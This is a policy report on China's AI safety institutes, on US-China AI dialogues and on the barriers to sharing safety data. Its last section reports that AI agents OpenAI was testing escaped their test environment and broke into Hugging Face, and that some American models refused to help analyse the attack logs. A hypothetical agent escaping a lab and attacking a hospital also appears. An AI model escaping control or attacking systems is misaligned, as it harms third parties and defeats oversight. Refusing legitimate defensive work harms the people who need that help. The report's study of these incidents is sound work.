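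Some Chinese scientists have warned about AI as bluntly as American critics have. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only Turing Award winner, told an AI conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings about existential risk. Chinese academics and industry leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Yao and Bengio.

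These contacts have continued since the travel limits began. Bengio and Xue spoke at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai in July 2026, where the subjects included open weights and AI systems that improve themselves, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory also spoke. Zeng sat on the international panel that gave DeepSeek a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer index.

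All this is hard to reconcile with a general ban on discussing AI danger with foreigners. Yao and Xue are free to warn about extinction, but they don't run DeepSeek's training and aren't a source of unpublished results about its models. The most useful sources of such results work inside the companies, and those are the people Bloomberg found on the travel lists. Bloomberg also warns that the policy could push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need approval.

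### CnAISDA and its members

Xue and Yao also helped build CnAISDA, the association that represents China among foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, lists development before safety, the reverse of the English name, and more accurately describes the body as a research network.

Singer and colleagues identify Tsinghua as its centre. The association's address and phone number are both there. The other members include:

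- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)**, a research centre with government backing.
- **Shanghai AI Laboratory** and **CAICT**, both of which test models.
- **The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)**, which, like CAICT, is under the industry ministry. It supports industry associations and does some military-related work.

CCID's inclusion is surprising because it had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination, or may represent industrial development alongside the safety specialists.

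| | CnAISDA | The first British and American institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing bodies | New government organisations |
| Link to the state | Government support, but unclear legal status | Part of the government |
| Main work | Representing China abroad and advising officials | Testing models, research and foreign contacts |
| Safety tests | Only by individual members | By the institute's own staff |

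Canada, France and India, like China, spread the work of an AI safety institute across a network of existing institutions. CnAISDA focuses on catastrophic risks, which the French and Indian bodies largely left aside when they launched.

CnAISDA's network form also reflects competition within China. Enthusiasm for a Chinese institute grew after a Beijing conference in June 2024, and institutions in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete for the role. Some set up websites presenting themselves as the Chinese institute. The government chose a network, which avoided picking one of them. CnAISDA first appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, so its first audience was mostly foreign.

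Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to secure a place in international discussions. They also describe its launch as a victory for scientists who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. Those scientists may have wanted a way to influence officials, and the association could serve both purposes.

CnAISDA has no known joint test with a foreign institute. Singer and colleagues describe none in the months after its launch, when CnAISDA had no testers of its own to contribute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members have tested models together, started in November 2024 without China. The British and American government institutes examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, without CnAISDA.

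CAICT and UK AISI could run a small joint test without giving up secrets or seeing the developer's private files. Each could download Kimi K3, ask it the same questions and compare scores with the other. Any disagreement would help them find mistakes in their methods. The lack of even this kind of test suggests that secrecy isn't the only obstacle. Institutes may also lack political approval, a trusted contact or a reason to spend staff time on it.

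### What governments have agreed

China has taken part in international talks on AI safety since November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain had invited China to the talks despite considerable controversy.

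The first US-China talks followed in May 2024. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing had at first given the idea a "cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. It changed its position after recognising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. Later that year the two governments agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety in China, they held no further formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

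Britain and China held an AI dialogue in May 2025. A year later, after Donald Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese government announced an official AI dialogue with the United States. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the foreign ministry described the leaders' discussion of AI as constructive. The announcement included no timetable, and the US government had made no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

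US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned talks in narrower terms than the Chinese side did. He wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and thought talks could begin in four to eight weeks. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, spoke of checking the brakes before setting off, which could cover almost any safety issue.

Specialists disagreed about whether the dialogue was worth having. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the administration was right to raise AI, because a dangerous model from either country could cause harm anywhere and Chinese models would soon match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expected Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. In DigiChina's *What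 Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

Following McGuire's advice could make Beijing less willing to share anything, if export controls were part of the reason it resisted talks before 2024. But more controls could also give it a stronger reason to bargain. The earlier episode doesn't show which effect is larger, because Beijing eventually agreed to talk while the controls remained in place.

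#### The September summit

Trump and Xi met again in Washington on September 25, 2026. The White House said they agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Geo News' *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

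Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, gives a weaker version in which the two sides agreed only to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other. Mills quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". The accounts may differ because Mills's article appeared a few hours before the others. In both versions, the two governments had no binding agreement on AI.

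CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A shared term does not help much if the governments disagree about what makes a system unsafe.

An incident channel could still be valuable. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua, warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and broke into an American hospital, a quick message explaining that it was an accident, with technical details for stopping the agent, could prevent retaliation and further damage.

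For that to happen, Chinese officials would first have to know about the escape. China's reporting rules don't clearly cover dangerous behaviour by an internal model. The channel can't be faster or more complete than the reports that companies send to their own governments.

#### Statements, data, tests and terms

| Date | Event | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Shared statement on AI risks |
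| May 2024 | First US-China talks | Later statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2025 | UK-China dialogue | Talks |
| May 2026 | US-China dialogue | Agreement to hold talks |
| September 2026 | Trump-Xi summit | Agreement on a channel for incidents |

None of these events is known to have led to a joint test of a model or a regular exchange of safety data. The September channel comes closest to a data exchange, but the two governments may never send anything important through it. The nuclear statement is the most specific commitment, but it concerns who decides to use a weapon and does not require either country to open an AI model to inspection.

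In July 2025 China also proposed a wider forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members. Its supporters can argue that the rules for AI should not be left to two powers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made that argument in May, when she called for poorer countries to take part in AI governance. But an organisation can require its members to attend meetings or pay for a secretariat without requiring them to test anything. The sharing of safety information depends less on the number of members than on whether the countries with frontier developers agree to it.

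Chinese experts have proposed more concrete steps. Xiao thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. Cai wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and evaluation methods, but said China would not let the United States define the rules alone. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted to turn the nuclear statement into detailed procedures and extend it to Britain, France and Russia. Four months later, the governments had taken up only the idea of communicating about incidents.

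### Obstacles on both sides

Cai also warned that security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. She was criticizing American policy, but less than two weeks later Bloomberg reported that China was restricting the movement of its own AI staff. China also introduced new AI export controls that autumn, although AI Safety in China concluded in October that they did not mean the end of open-weight models.

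American sanctions can reach the institutions that would take part in joint safety work. In March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch, the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. The listing does not forbid British or American scientists from discussing safety with BAAI, but it makes lawyers cautious about sharing software or equipment, and other Chinese institutes have to consider that they could be listed next. American accusations of large-scale distillation have added to the threat of sanctions against Chinese developers.

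US policy has also been inconsistent. The former official interviewed by ChinaTalk said that the Trump administration initially dismissed AI safety. The administration renamed the American safety institute CAISI. Singer and colleagues thought in mid-2025 that uncertainty about the institute's future made cooperation harder. A Chinese scientist who had arranged a project with the old institute could reasonably have wondered whether the new one would honour it.

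China's contribution to the problem is harder to measure because so much of it is undisclosed. CnAISDA's leaders say they have government support, but a foreign partner can't tell whether they have authority to commit the government to anything. CAICT has withheld the names of most models it tested. The travel lists are secret, and the reported requirement for travel approval could stop a company's safety lead from attending a meeting that the Chinese government had publicly endorsed.

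Each government's restrictions also encourage the other's. The investment rules reported by The Jerusalem Post let Beijing ban trade with foreign entities if their home countries restrict Chinese investment. These restrictions can harm safety work even if neither government opposes it, because a scientist who wants to compare test results needs the same visas, data transfers and permissions that officials have restricted to protect commercial and military technology.

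### What Chinese readers learned from OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two American safety research groups, published an independent investigation. Both reports also came out in Chinese, according to ChinaTalk, which followed the reaction in China.

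Three days later, *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, carried a prominent article that drew on both reports. The article was mostly neutral and technical, and described detecting such behaviour as a question that safety research could no longer avoid. The newspaper also interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at CCID, which is a member of CnAISDA. He recommended treating every AI agent as a possible insider threat, with limited permissions, constant monitoring and automatic isolation. An American company's public failure had led to this practical advice without any meeting between governments.

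Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, had discussed the incident in July, before the full reports came out. He was most concerned about persistence, because an agent that never tires can fail thousands of times and still break in. He also asked for disclosures to separate confirmed facts from speculation more rigorously, since AI makes it easy to produce technical analysis that merely looks convincing.

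Readers in China could also check a popular claim against the published reports. Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to examine its logs because American models accessed online refused to process details of the attack. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", and state-run accounts on Weibo promoted similar headlines. A Hugging Face manager did say that GLM-5.2 had helped the company contain the attack quickly. But Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who read both reports, found no evidence that open models had provided much defence while the attack was under way.

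On August 30, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue. It said that Washington had labelled cheaper, more open Chinese models as threats, and it asked for a scientific definition of safety that both sides could accept. The complaint has some merit, because American companies benefit when customers think Chinese models are unsafe. It would be stronger if Chinese institutions published enough test results to support their own definition.

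No comparable Chinese report appears to exist that combines a developer's detailed account of a real incident with an outside investigation. The nearest equivalent is MiniMax's December announcement about what M4 could do to the company's own systems. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek is independent and detailed, but it describes planned tests, not an accident.

There may have been no similar incident to report. When Reuters reviewed studies of Chinese agents in September, it found no evidence that any had escaped their operators' control. OpenAI also had less freedom to stay silent than the comparison suggests, because its agents had attacked another company, which had its own logs and could have disclosed the attack itself. MiniMax disclosed behaviour that seems to have affected only its own systems, so in that respect its announcement was more voluntary than OpenAI's report.

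A Chinese company in OpenAI's position would have more reasons to hesitate. China's rules on software vulnerabilities bar researchers from giving most unpublished details to foreigners, and the company's engineers might need approval to meet the victim abroad. The new US-China channel could carry a warning, but both governments could keep it secret. Hugging Face's users, and security engineers like Huang, would learn from it only if somebody also published a report.
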